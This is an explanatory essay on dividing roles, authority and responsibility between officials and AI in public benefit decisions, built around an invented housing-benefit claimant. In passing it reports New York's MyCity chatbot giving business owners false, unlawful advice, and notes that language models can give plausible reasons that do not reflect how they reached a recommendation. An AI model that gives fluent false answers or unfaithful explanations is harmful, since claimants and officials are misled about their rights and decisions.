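# Assigning roles, authority and responsibility between people and AI in public decisions

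## How AI enters a public decision

A public decision is a decision by or for a public body that changes what a person receives, owes or may do. Examples are housing benefit awards, tax assessments and visa refusals. Large agencies make millions of these decisions. They have used computers in the work since the 1960s, at first to store files and print letters, and computers now decide many cases themselves. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report in *Automated Discretion* (2020) that in the Netherlands a computer decided 77% of child benefit claims in 2014, and that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In the UK, a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that automation at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, had handled 44.46 million claims, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

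Some of these systems have been challenged in court. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting behind a national relief grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). When officials, software and its suppliers all contribute to a refusal, it can be hard to tell who made the decision and who could have changed it.

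### Rules, learned models and language models

Programmers write the oldest kind of system by hand as a set of if-then rules, such as "if the applicant's income is above the limit, then refuse." The OECD notes in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* that some people would not count such rules as AI. To build a learned model, developers supply past cases and their outcomes, and an algorithm works out which facts tend to go with which outcome, so nobody writes the rules in advance. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large amount of text to produce new text, and staff can use it for many tasks by typing instructions. An agent is usually a language model with access to other software, which lets it search records or fill in forms without a person prompting each step.

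Governments use all of these. Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, runs on hand-written rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a learned model to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and the model is simple enough for experts to see which facts raise a score. New York City used a language model for MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, and it produced false advice that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. These examples come from *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), which divides the field more finely, into five types.

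A hand-written rule is easier to read than most learned models, but it can do just as much harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

### One claim, stage by stage

Joan Pryce, an invented claimant, is a hotel cleaner whose employer has cut her hours. She applies for a housing benefit, also invented, that is open to anyone whose income is below a fixed limit.

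The agency's system can fill in most of Joan's claim form, taking her earnings from the tax office and her address from the population register. Joan can correct the entries, and a clerk can ring her employer. Dutch child benefit already works much like this. Registering a birth starts the claim, and in standard cases the parents only have to check it. But Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies mostly reuse one another's data without checking its substance, and expect citizens to report mistakes. Suppose the tax record still shows wages from a laundry where Joan stopped working in March, and she overlooks the entry.

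A system then classifies Joan, here as "income above the line", or scores how likely her claim is to contain an error or fraud. Since about 2022 the DWP has used a model it trained on past fraudulent claims to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Staff review the claims that score above a threshold. People do little in individual cases at this stage, but they influence it earlier, when they choose the data and set the threshold.

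The classification becomes a recommendation when the system shows an official a proposed outcome or a warning. Michigan has such a tool for food aid, which flags possible errors before a caseworker approves a claim. According to Suzanne Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars per review. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. The system proposes refusing Joan's claim. Her caseworker can open the file, telephone her and learn about the laundry, if he has the time and some reason to doubt the proposal.

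The next step is the decision itself. An official can make it, or the system can issue it with no official involved, and many agencies split the work between the two. The Kansas labor department leaves some adjudication to machines so that staff can concentrate on cases that need judgment, as PYMNTS reports in *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Social Security Scotland, the Scottish benefits agency, has described a more cautious split for its winter heating payments. The computer makes the award when it finds that a person meets the criteria. When it finds that they do not, it makes no automatic award, and caseworkers handle any application the person then submits.

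Agencies and their critics sometimes disagree about where the decision begins. The DWP has maintained that it automates only processing steps and that decisions remain with the Secretary of State. The law reform organisation JUSTICE, in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), replied that in many cases the automation was nonetheless leading to significant errors in decisions. Joan's claim shows how this can happen. The rule allows only one result once the laundry money is in the file, so copying her wages from the tax office determines the result, even though it looks like mere processing.

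The agency then has to tell Joan about the decision. The system can assemble a letter from standard paragraphs, or a person can write down the actual reason. If the letter says only that her income is too high, Joan may never guess that the laundry is the reason. Sometimes people get no letter. Dutch child benefit, for example, changes when a child turns 6 or 12, but parents don't receive the underlying decision unless they ask for it.

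If Joan objects, her claim goes to review. Software can register the objection and run the same rules again, but on the same data it will produce the same refusal, whereas a person can look at her last payslip from the laundry. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student grant system that began in 1986, in which the computer made and printed each decision, and an official looked at the case only if the student lodged a formal objection.

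Correction is a separate stage that is easy to forget. A reviewer who agrees with Joan must replace the refusal, pay her what she missed and get the laundry record corrected, including any copies that other agencies hold. Zouridis and colleagues found Dutch systems in which staff could not delete the two-digit code that stored a decision, even after the agency had withdrawn the decision. They could only attach a note saying that the code was wrong. Joan could therefore win her case and still have the incorrect laundry record come up in her next application.

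### Role, authority, responsibility and the power to contest

An agency can divide the roles, authority and responsibility for Joan's claim between people and AI in many ways. A role is the task that a person or system has in the decision, such as scoring, recommending, deciding or reviewing. Authority is the legal and practical power to make the decision or replace it with another. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Software can fill almost any role, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay damages, so responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation. Joan holds none of the three, but she needs contestability, which is the ability to learn of the decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

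British law openly separates role from responsibility. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions. The computer may therefore decide, while responsibility stays with an officer who has never seen Joan's file. He is responsible for the computer's operation, but it is less clear how far he must answer for one mistaken refusal. Counsel reads the section as presuming human responsibility, and suggests that a fully automated process with little oversight might breach it. Australian law similarly lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, according to guidance from Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits there.

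It is also possible to name an official as the decider and leave him nothing to decide. Dutch student grants went through such a period before 1986. Officials remained formally responsible for assessing each application, but by the early 1980s their leeway had shrunk to accepting or rejecting what the computer proposed. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button" to accept it. Put Joan's caseworker in that position. His name is on the refusal. He has four minutes for each claim, he cannot edit the income figure, and a rejected proposal goes back into the queue with the same laundry wages in it. He has the role of decider and the responsibility that goes with it, and the authority is somewhere else. (Australian aged-care assessors have worked under an even tighter arrangement, with no way to change the result.)

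Official assurances that a human makes the decision therefore need checking. A spokesperson for Michigan's health department said of the food aid tool that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". That assigns responsibility to the specialist, but it doesn't show whether she has the time, the information and her managers' support to go against a flag.

### Where discretion goes

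Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a particular case. An official can have authority without discretion. For example, if the law requires officials to refuse every applicant whose income is above a set limit, the official who signs the decision has the power to refuse such an applicant but cannot choose to approve them.

In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. He argued that their routines in effect become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis traced what happened to street-level bureaucracy as computers arrived in large Dutch agencies. The student grants office was a typical example before computers arrived. Officials knew many of the students personally and estimated the incomes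 of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave girls smaller grants because they reasoned that girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

Computers gradually eroded this freedom. Whenever the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it, until staff were typing in forms and the software was making the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, applicants entered the data themselves and the typists' jobs disappeared. This left a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and maintain the systems, run the production process, or answer queries and objections.

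| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Staff at the core of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in carrying out the law | Ample | Little | None |

The handling of Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer sent out a fixed fine, and the prosecutor no longer had the power to reduce it for a missing sign.

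Somebody still had to make choices when turning the statute into code. Bovens and Zouridis regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of the street-level bureaucrats, since they settle what vague terms mean and how one system connects to another. The designers of the student grant software, for instance, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. In Joan's case, somebody who had never heard of her decided that "income" meant the figure in the tax record rather than last month's pay, and that one decision applied to every claimant. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that a front-line official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses as a partial remedy,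 so that citizens could bring forward circumstances that the software does not cover.

Researchers disagree about how completely discretion moves. Zouridis and colleagues (2020) found that software developers had gained still more freedom and that data analysts had joined them, although ministers and senior managers must still formally approve what the developers propose. Their chapter also cites research by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line staff kept some room for interpretation, but the computer system hid it. The theory also covers only large agencies that process routine cases under detailed rules. Front-line staff elsewhere still have discretion. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied cases in which staff at a homelessness service overrode the recommended result. Overrides became more common when scarce housing places had just become available, and they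 peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staff who have discretion evidently do not always decide on the merits of the case alone.

Sharing a decision between an official and a machine can also be risky. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000, by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three. Legal quality is a narrow measure, though, because a refusal can apply the rule perfectly in a case where an old-fashioned official would have found a way to avoid refusing.

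### Two questions and four views

Joan's caseworker may have let the refusal through because he did not understand where the income figure came from, or he may have understood but had no power to change it. Training or a better explanation on his screen would help only in the first case. One question, then, is whether public decisions involving AI go wrong mainly because people understand the systems poorly or because the roles around them are poorly designed. A second question, which matters more to Joan, is which arrangements let people get outcomes changed.

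Some people emphasize technical understanding, arguing that officials, lawyers and researchers misjudge AI systems because they do not know what kind of system they are dealing with or how it works. Others blame the design of roles, and think even a well-understood system will do harm if nobody has settled who decides, who may overrule and who is responsible for the result. A third group wants the agency to bear the burden of proof before anyone starts to oversee a system. Green (2025) argues in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* that governments should demand concrete evidence that a tool is reliable, useful to staff and good for their decisions before adopting it. A fourth group would let machines decide more cases by themselves, because they think officials are often slower, less consistent and more prone to error than the systems they supervise.

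## The view that the main problem is technical understanding

People who hold this view argue that nobody can do the jobs around a system well without knowing what it is and how it tends to fail. Those jobs include choosing it from what suppliers offer, noticing when its recommendations look wrong, and sometimes examining it later as an auditor or a claimant's lawyer. Suppose Joan's claim also carries a fraud score of 80. A caseworker who takes the score for a finding about Joan will treat her as a suspect. If he knows that it is a statistical guess from other people's past claims, he may ring her instead. On this view, even if the agency names him as the decider and gives him every power it has, he will still go wrong if he misreads the score.

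General knowledge about AI is of limited help, because AI systems fail in different ways and a check that works on one can be useless on another.

### Five types of system

Rystrøm and colleagues develop this last point in detail. They define their five types so that an outsider can usually tell which type a system is without seeing its code.

| Type | What sets it apart | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
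| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Miscoded rules, or thousands of rules that interact in ways nobody foresaw |
| Glass-box | The rules come from past data, and experts can read them | Repeats old inequalities and fits unusual cases badly |
| Black-box | The rules come from past data, and even experts cannot read them | Bias with no single rule to correct, and decisions that are hard to justify |
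| General-purpose | Developers train it for broad abilities, and agencies adapt it to a task | Fluent but false answers and explanations |
| Agentic | It pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems | Uneven reliability, and actions that nobody reviews one by one |

General-purpose and agentic systems are usually black boxes too, so the difficulties pile up towards the bottom of the table.

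The type of system determines what a supervisor can usefully do. An auditor can look for mistakes in Florida's ACCESS or the Allegheny model by reading the rules or the formula. Reading would not have worked on the recruitment model that Amazon built from ten years of résumés and later scrapped. The model marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, but the bias was spread through the whole model, so an auditor would have had to feed it test résumés and compare the results. If a caseworker asks a language model why it recommended a refusal, it will give a plausible reason, but that reason may not match how the model reached its recommendation. An agent may already have acted by the time anyone reads its output, so somebody has to watch it while it works and be able to stop it.

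Rystrøm and colleagues also offer a test for how much technical detail is enough. They list five things people want from good government: transparency, explanations, equal treatment, an agency that can manage its own systems, and somebody who answers for the result. A technical difference matters if it changes any of these. Whether a prediction comes from a random forest or a support vector machine, two common statistical methods, usually doesn't, so a researcher can leave it out. An improvement that only makes predictions more accurate doesn't count as a new type either. That exclusion is debatable, since a model that is wrong half as often will wrongly refuse fewer people, even though people can inspect and contest its decisions no more than before.

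To see whether researchers make these distinctions, Rystrøm and colleagues took the most-cited papers on AI in government from each year between 2019 and 2025 and kept the 91 that treated AI as their subject. They could not tell which type of system 50 of the papers (55%) had studied. In 31%, the paper raised concerns about one type of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions beyond the system they had studied. A 2019 article by Wirtz and colleagues, for instance, presented opacity and biased training data as problems of AI in general, although its list of applications included rule-based systems, which have no training data. The rates did not improve over the seven years. None of the papers studied agents in use, and only 11 clearly studied general-purpose systems.

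One loose claim was enough to flag a whole paper, which raises the percentages. The rechecking lowers them, because a second author checked every flag and removed 20 of the 148, but nobody rechecked the claims that the first reader had passed. A bigger limitation is that the review covers only scholars. Officials who read these papers may well apply a lesson about one system to another, but the review did not follow any official or any claim.

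### Secrecy, lack of skill and the nature of the model

A person can know what type of system is in use without seeing how it reached a result. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning separates three obstacles, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) acknowledged it had previously conflated. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency deliberately hides how the system works. The second is lack of skill, because only people with technical training can follow the workings. The third is the nature of the model, which represents the world so differently from the way people understand it that its workings stay obscure.

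Each obstacle needs its own remedy. If the supplier of Joan's fraud score treats the formula as a trade secret, the agency needs a contract that makes the supplier disclose it, and a statistics course for her caseworker won't help. If the agency already has the formula but nobody in the office can read it, the course is worth paying for. But if the model combines four hundred facts in a way that no expert can put into words, neither disclosure nor training will yield a reason to put in Joan's letter, and the agency has to pick a simpler model or settle for a partial explanation. In a passage that DataEthics quotes, Burrell hoped that lawyers, social scientists, computer scientists and experts in the relevant field might "chip away" at the problem together, with members of the public reporting the exclusions they experience.

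### A counterfactual explanation in numbers

A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have had to be different for a system to reach another result. It is a partial explanation, but it works even when nobody can understand how the model reaches its results. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017.

Suppose Joan applies to the agency for a hardship loan while she waits for her housing benefit. A model scores each applicant, and the agency lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. Neither Joan nor her caseworker can see the formula, which is:

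score = 60 + months in current job − (6 × missed rent payments) − (8 × employers on the tax record)

Joan has worked at the hotel for 14 months and has missed one rent payment. The tax record lists two employers because it still includes the laundry. Her score is 60 + 14 − 6 − 16 = 52, and the agency refuses the loan. To find a counterfactual, a program changes one fact about her and uses the model to compute a new score.

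| Change to Joan's facts | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refused |
| No missed rent payment | 58 | Refused |
| One employer instead of two | 60 | Granted |
| 22 months in the job instead of 14 | 60 | Granted |

The program needs only the scores, not the formula. With more facts to vary, it would use a more efficient search method, but the principle would be the same.

The agency can now tell Joan that she would have got the loan with one employer instead of two. She has only one, so she can spot the mistake and go straight to the laundry. The agency could just as truthfully tell her that she needed another eight months in her job, but then she might just wait, and the mistake would stay in her record.

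Someone therefore has to choose which counterfactual Joan gets. The program looks for the facts closest to hers that would make the model's output at least 60. "Closest" has no natural meaning here, so a designer has to decide whether one employer is a smaller change than eight months. The explanation also doesn't show whether the agency should count employers at all. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that explanations of black-box systems are local approximations, so what holds for Joan may not hold for the next applicant. Even a good explanation is rarely enough by itself to overturn a decision.

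### Training, in-house experts and readable models

Supporters of this view want governments to train their staff and hire people who understand the technology, and there is plenty of evidence that governments lack both training and expertise. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* brings together several surveys. In one, 70% of UK government bodies said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. In a trade union study of 2,000 Australian public servants in late 2024, 92% said they had received no training in using AI, and 16% felt equipped to use it. Only a fifth of US state chief information officers were at least slightly confident that their technology staff had the expertise to respond to generative AI.

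These figures date from 2024, and some governments have acted since. Australia, for example, opened a basic training module to all its public servants that October. The surveys also asked people what they thought of their own or their colleagues' skills, mostly skills for adopting AI. Finding out whether trained officials catch more mistakes takes an experiment.

The case for in-house experts applies to buying systems as much as to supervising them. According to the OECD, governments without enough skilled staff come to rely too heavily on contractors, who can cost three to four times as much per person as employees. The agency's own skills then decline further, until it struggles to judge what vendors are offering or even to work out which skills to recruit. General-purpose systems make it easier to rely on outsiders, because an agency can cite the developer's test results instead of testing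 the system on its own work. Rystrøm and colleagues think this is what went wrong with MyCity, the New York chatbot that gave business owners unlawful advice.

Agencies can avoid part of the problem by choosing interpretable models, which people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than attempts to explain black boxes afterwards. Some evidence suggests that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a simple formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that draws on 137.

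Rystrøm and colleagues are less hopeful because they see an inevitable trade-off. A readable model has to stay fairly simple, and the easiest way for its designers to get acceptable results is to fit the majority and neglect minority groups and complicated cases. Larger models are also harder to read, since hardly anyone can take in a formula with thousands of variables. But much benefits work relies on only a few dozen entries on a form, and there a readable model seems the better choice. Black-box models have their clearest advantage with images and other material that doesn't fit into a table.

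### The EU's duty to teach staff about AI

The European Union wrote a requirement for people to understand AI into law and then relaxed it. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It applies to organisations that develop AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers), so it covers benefits agencies as well as software companies. The original wording required them to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*.

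That duty began to apply in February 2025. In November the European Commission proposed moving it from organisations to the EU and national authorities, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The EU's data protection board, the EDPB, and its data protection supervisor recommended that organisations keep the duty. Lawmakers agreed a compromise in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. It adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

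According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and would particularly burden smaller enterprises. These are poor reasons to relax the obligations for a national benefits agency, which gets the same relief.

The new duty leaves organisations a lot of freedom. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that they don't need standardised training, certificates or an AI officer. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed, and recommends keeping good records of any training. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected people like Joan, but organisations only have to support the literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI for them, so the agency doesn't have to teach her about AI.

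### A British duty to inquire

In Britain, an older legal duty might require officials to find out about the systems they rely on. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, derives this argument from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (reported in 1977), a dispute about grammar schools.

Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep them, which left it little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the new council's decision unreasonable and directed it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information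 he needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Later judges have limited this duty to inquire. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that deciding what to look into is mainly up to the public authority. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if more inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal repeated that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

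Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that the courts' lenient test is strict enough for AI and suggests that judges look harder where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system may become so central to a decision that deciding without it would be irrational. The law firm Browne Jacobson has similarly warned councils that they may struggle to defend their decisions if they cannot explain where their key data came from, or how relevant and accurate the data are.

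Joan's lawyer could use this argument to ask what the agency knew about errors in the tax records before it relied on them. But the argument is weaker in a case like hers than it might seem. If the duty grows with discretion, it should be lighter where a fixed income limit decides the claim, and agencies automate such decisions most readily. The agency might also satisfy the duty with a good test report at head office that her caseworker has never seen. And an authority could establish that a system is reliable without anyone learning how it works inside, so Huq's argument requires less technical understanding than some supporters of this view would like.

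### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

The main objection is that understanding a system does not give people the power to correct its mistakes. If Joan's caseworker takes every course on offer, he may come to suspect that her income figure is wrong and be better able to explain why, but he still cannot edit it before he signs the decision. Joan would be similarly stuck if she received a perfect explanation of the decision but had nobody to send it to.

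Rystrøm and colleagues concede much of this. They write that technical detail must complement the study of organisations, not replace it, because identical algorithms can have different results in different settings. They also cite the political scientist Madalina Busuioc's point that whether transparency makes anyone accountable depends on how the agency designs its procedures.

Supporters reply that people who have power without knowledge use it blindly. At four minutes each, the caseworker reviews 120 proposals in an eight-hour day. If he can change the results but understands them no better than before, he can't tell which are wrong. He may accept them all, or change the results only for claimants who sound honest on the telephone. His managers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they can switch the system off but must first realise that it is failing.

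This reply is convincing, but it shows only that understanding is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The caseworker's locked income field is just as much of an obstacle as a lack of understanding. The reply also leaves open how much each person has to understand. To correct Joan's claim, her caseworker needs to know that tax records can be out of date. He doesn't need to know the difference between a glass-box and a black-box model, but the person who buys the agency's next scoring model does.

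## The view that the main problem is how roles are designed

Training would leave the locked income field in place, along with other faults in the caseworker's job. He has four minutes, but phoning Joan would take ten. His screen shows only the figures the system used, so he has nothing to check them against. If he rejects the proposal, his manager counts it against him at his annual appraisal. People who blame the design of roles argue that nobody could do this job well, and that agencies should redesign it before they spend money on training.

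In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time, productivity targets and the approval of superiors make it rational for officials to rely on a system's output. Spatola warns policymakers not to "confuse human presence with human judgment".

A lack of power may even look like a lack of understanding. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Some of the public servants who say in surveys that they feel ill-equipped to use AI may therefore lack power as well as training. This is a guess, because the experiment recorded how people felt, and overseeing a drone is very different from handling a benefit claim.

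### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an individual automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price write that lawmakers often require one without saying what the person is for. They list nine roles, by which they mean purposes the person can serve.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Joan's caseworker in this role |
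|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, bias and results that don't fit the case | Spots the laundry wages |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Handles claims by hand during a failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Tells Joan which wages put her over the limit |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Listens to her |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Signs the refusal |
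| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Appears in the agency's press release |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Approves refusals singly, so that thousands can't go out overnight |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | Stays on the payroll |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Types in her details and explains the jargon |

These roles call for different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to see how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all. An agency that hasn't said which role it wants therefore cannot work out which powers to give the caseworker, or tell later whether the caseworker has succeeded.

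Agencies tend to want the same person to fill several of these roles. If Joan's caseworker telephones 12 of his 120 claimants a day for ten minutes each, he has three minutes and twenty seconds left for each of the others. Writing proper reasons would take even more time. The delay is fine if the agency put him there to slow the system down, but if it bought the system to clear a backlog, his manager will call the delay a failure. He can easily end up giving every claim a quick glance, a standard paragraph and a signature, and so fill none of the roles properly.

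Some combinations can get people into trouble whichever choice they make. Many US states make doctors consult a monitoring algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes one such tool, NarxCare, insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Crootof and colleagues expect this to discourage doctors from correcting the tool, even though researchers worry that it flags cancer patients as people shopping around for drugs.

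The official reason for keeping a person in the process may also hide the real one. A profession that wants to protect its jobs can say that its members are needed to catch errors. That may be true, but if everyone accepts it without checking, nobody asks whether a better algorithm would catch more.

Adding a human reviewer does not ensure accurate decisions, as a case from Michigan shows. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole improvement. Even if it does, it was a poor safeguard because it let through so many false accusations. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

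### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to state exactly what an overseer needs. They assume that the main aim of human oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A "pseudo-option" doesn't count, because it only seems to make a difference. Examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. The caseworker's power to reject Joan's refusal is a pseudo-option, since the claim comes back unchanged.
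- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when. It needn't be perfect. The caseworker knows that tax records go out of date, but nothing tells him that Joan left the laundry in March.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. People can lose it through exhaustion, or because the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The caseworker may have little left by his hundredth claim.
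- Fitting intentions are a wish to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. A caseworker with a target for refusals may be trying to do something else.

On a common philosophical account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize their position as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." If they are right, an agency that gives its caseworker no real power loses its moral grounds for blaming him for the outcome. They caution that the law may define responsibility differently.

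Knowledge is only one of the four conditions, which fits the view that the main problem is how roles are designed. But of the 16 factors that Sterz and colleagues chart as helping or hindering oversight, training is the only one they credit with helping to meet all four conditions. For instance, training can teach people to notice when their attention is slipping or to use controls they would otherwise handle badly, but it cannot supply a control that the software lacks. Sterz and colleagues based the chart on earlier research and their own reasoning, and did not measure which factor matters most.

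An agency that accepts all this still has to decide who acts at which point. Each of the usual arrangements makes one kind of error less likely and another more likely.

### The system recommends and an official decides

The system works out a result and shows it to an official, who accepts or replaces it. Michigan's food aid tool and the system that proposes Joan's refusal both work roughly like this.

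The arrangement guards against errors in cases the designers did not foresee. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, a program that calculates a treatment's risk may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

Showing officials the system's recommendation first invites deference, because they then tend to notice the facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and becomes more likely to conclude that the risk is high. Experiments are needed to show how often officials defer, but an agency can change the order of the steps by having the official form a view of the case before the recommendation appears. This takes up much of the time the system was meant to save, so an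 agency might reserve it for proposed refusals, where a mistake would hurt the claimant most.

### The system selects cases for review

Here the system only selects whose case an official will look at. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the DWP is testing an AI model to help pick claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether Universal Credit claims are correct. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. The reviews have expanded rapidly since 2022. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect them to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

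Selection is meant to stop staff from spending time on claims that are probably fine. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment of the older model that scores requests for advance payments, says that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and would add steps for every honest claimant.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an error. Its model picks 100 for review, and 30 of those turn out to be wrong. That is a good result, because picking at random would have found about five. But 70 people have had to prove that their correct claims were correct, and 20 wrong claims remain among the 900 unreviewed ones. If the agency then retrains the model only on the reviewed claims, the model will learn nothing from those 20. The agency can find out about such errors by also reviewing a small random sample of the claims the model passed over.

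The model may also keep picking the same kinds of people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal DWP analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools. The analyses showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness, as the group reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. These findings do not show how the model now on trial behaves, but they are a good reason to publish the same figures for it.

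In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals proved justified and how the rates differed between protected groups. The DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Because that statement covers only direct referrals for fraud investigation, it is consistent with using a model to select claims for review, which is a different procedure. Staff may well make every decision about a claim once they open it, but if the model determines which claims they open, it has already determined who must produce documents.

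### The system may approve but only an official may refuse

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The department began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system to applications from all other countries in 2022. The department says the software sorts applications by how complex they appear. It can find that the simplest ones meet the eligibility rules. An officer still checks those applicants for security problems or a criminal record and makes the final decision. The remaining applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The software cannot refuse anybody and doesn't recommend refusals.

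This guards against a refusal that no person has considered. Social Security Scotland applies the same idea to its winter heating payments. Joan would benefit from it too, because her claim would at least reach an official, though he would still need some way to find out about the laundry.

Wrong approvals become more likely because the easy route has the fewest checks. They can also do harm, since a family that receives too much benefit for a year may have to pay it back.

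A less obvious danger is that if the software approves the easy cases, officers may start to assume that any case they receive has something wrong with it, even though nobody has recommended a refusal. The agency can weaken this assumption by also sending officers a random share of the easy cases without labelling them. Their decisions on these cases would also show whether they agree with the software's approvals.

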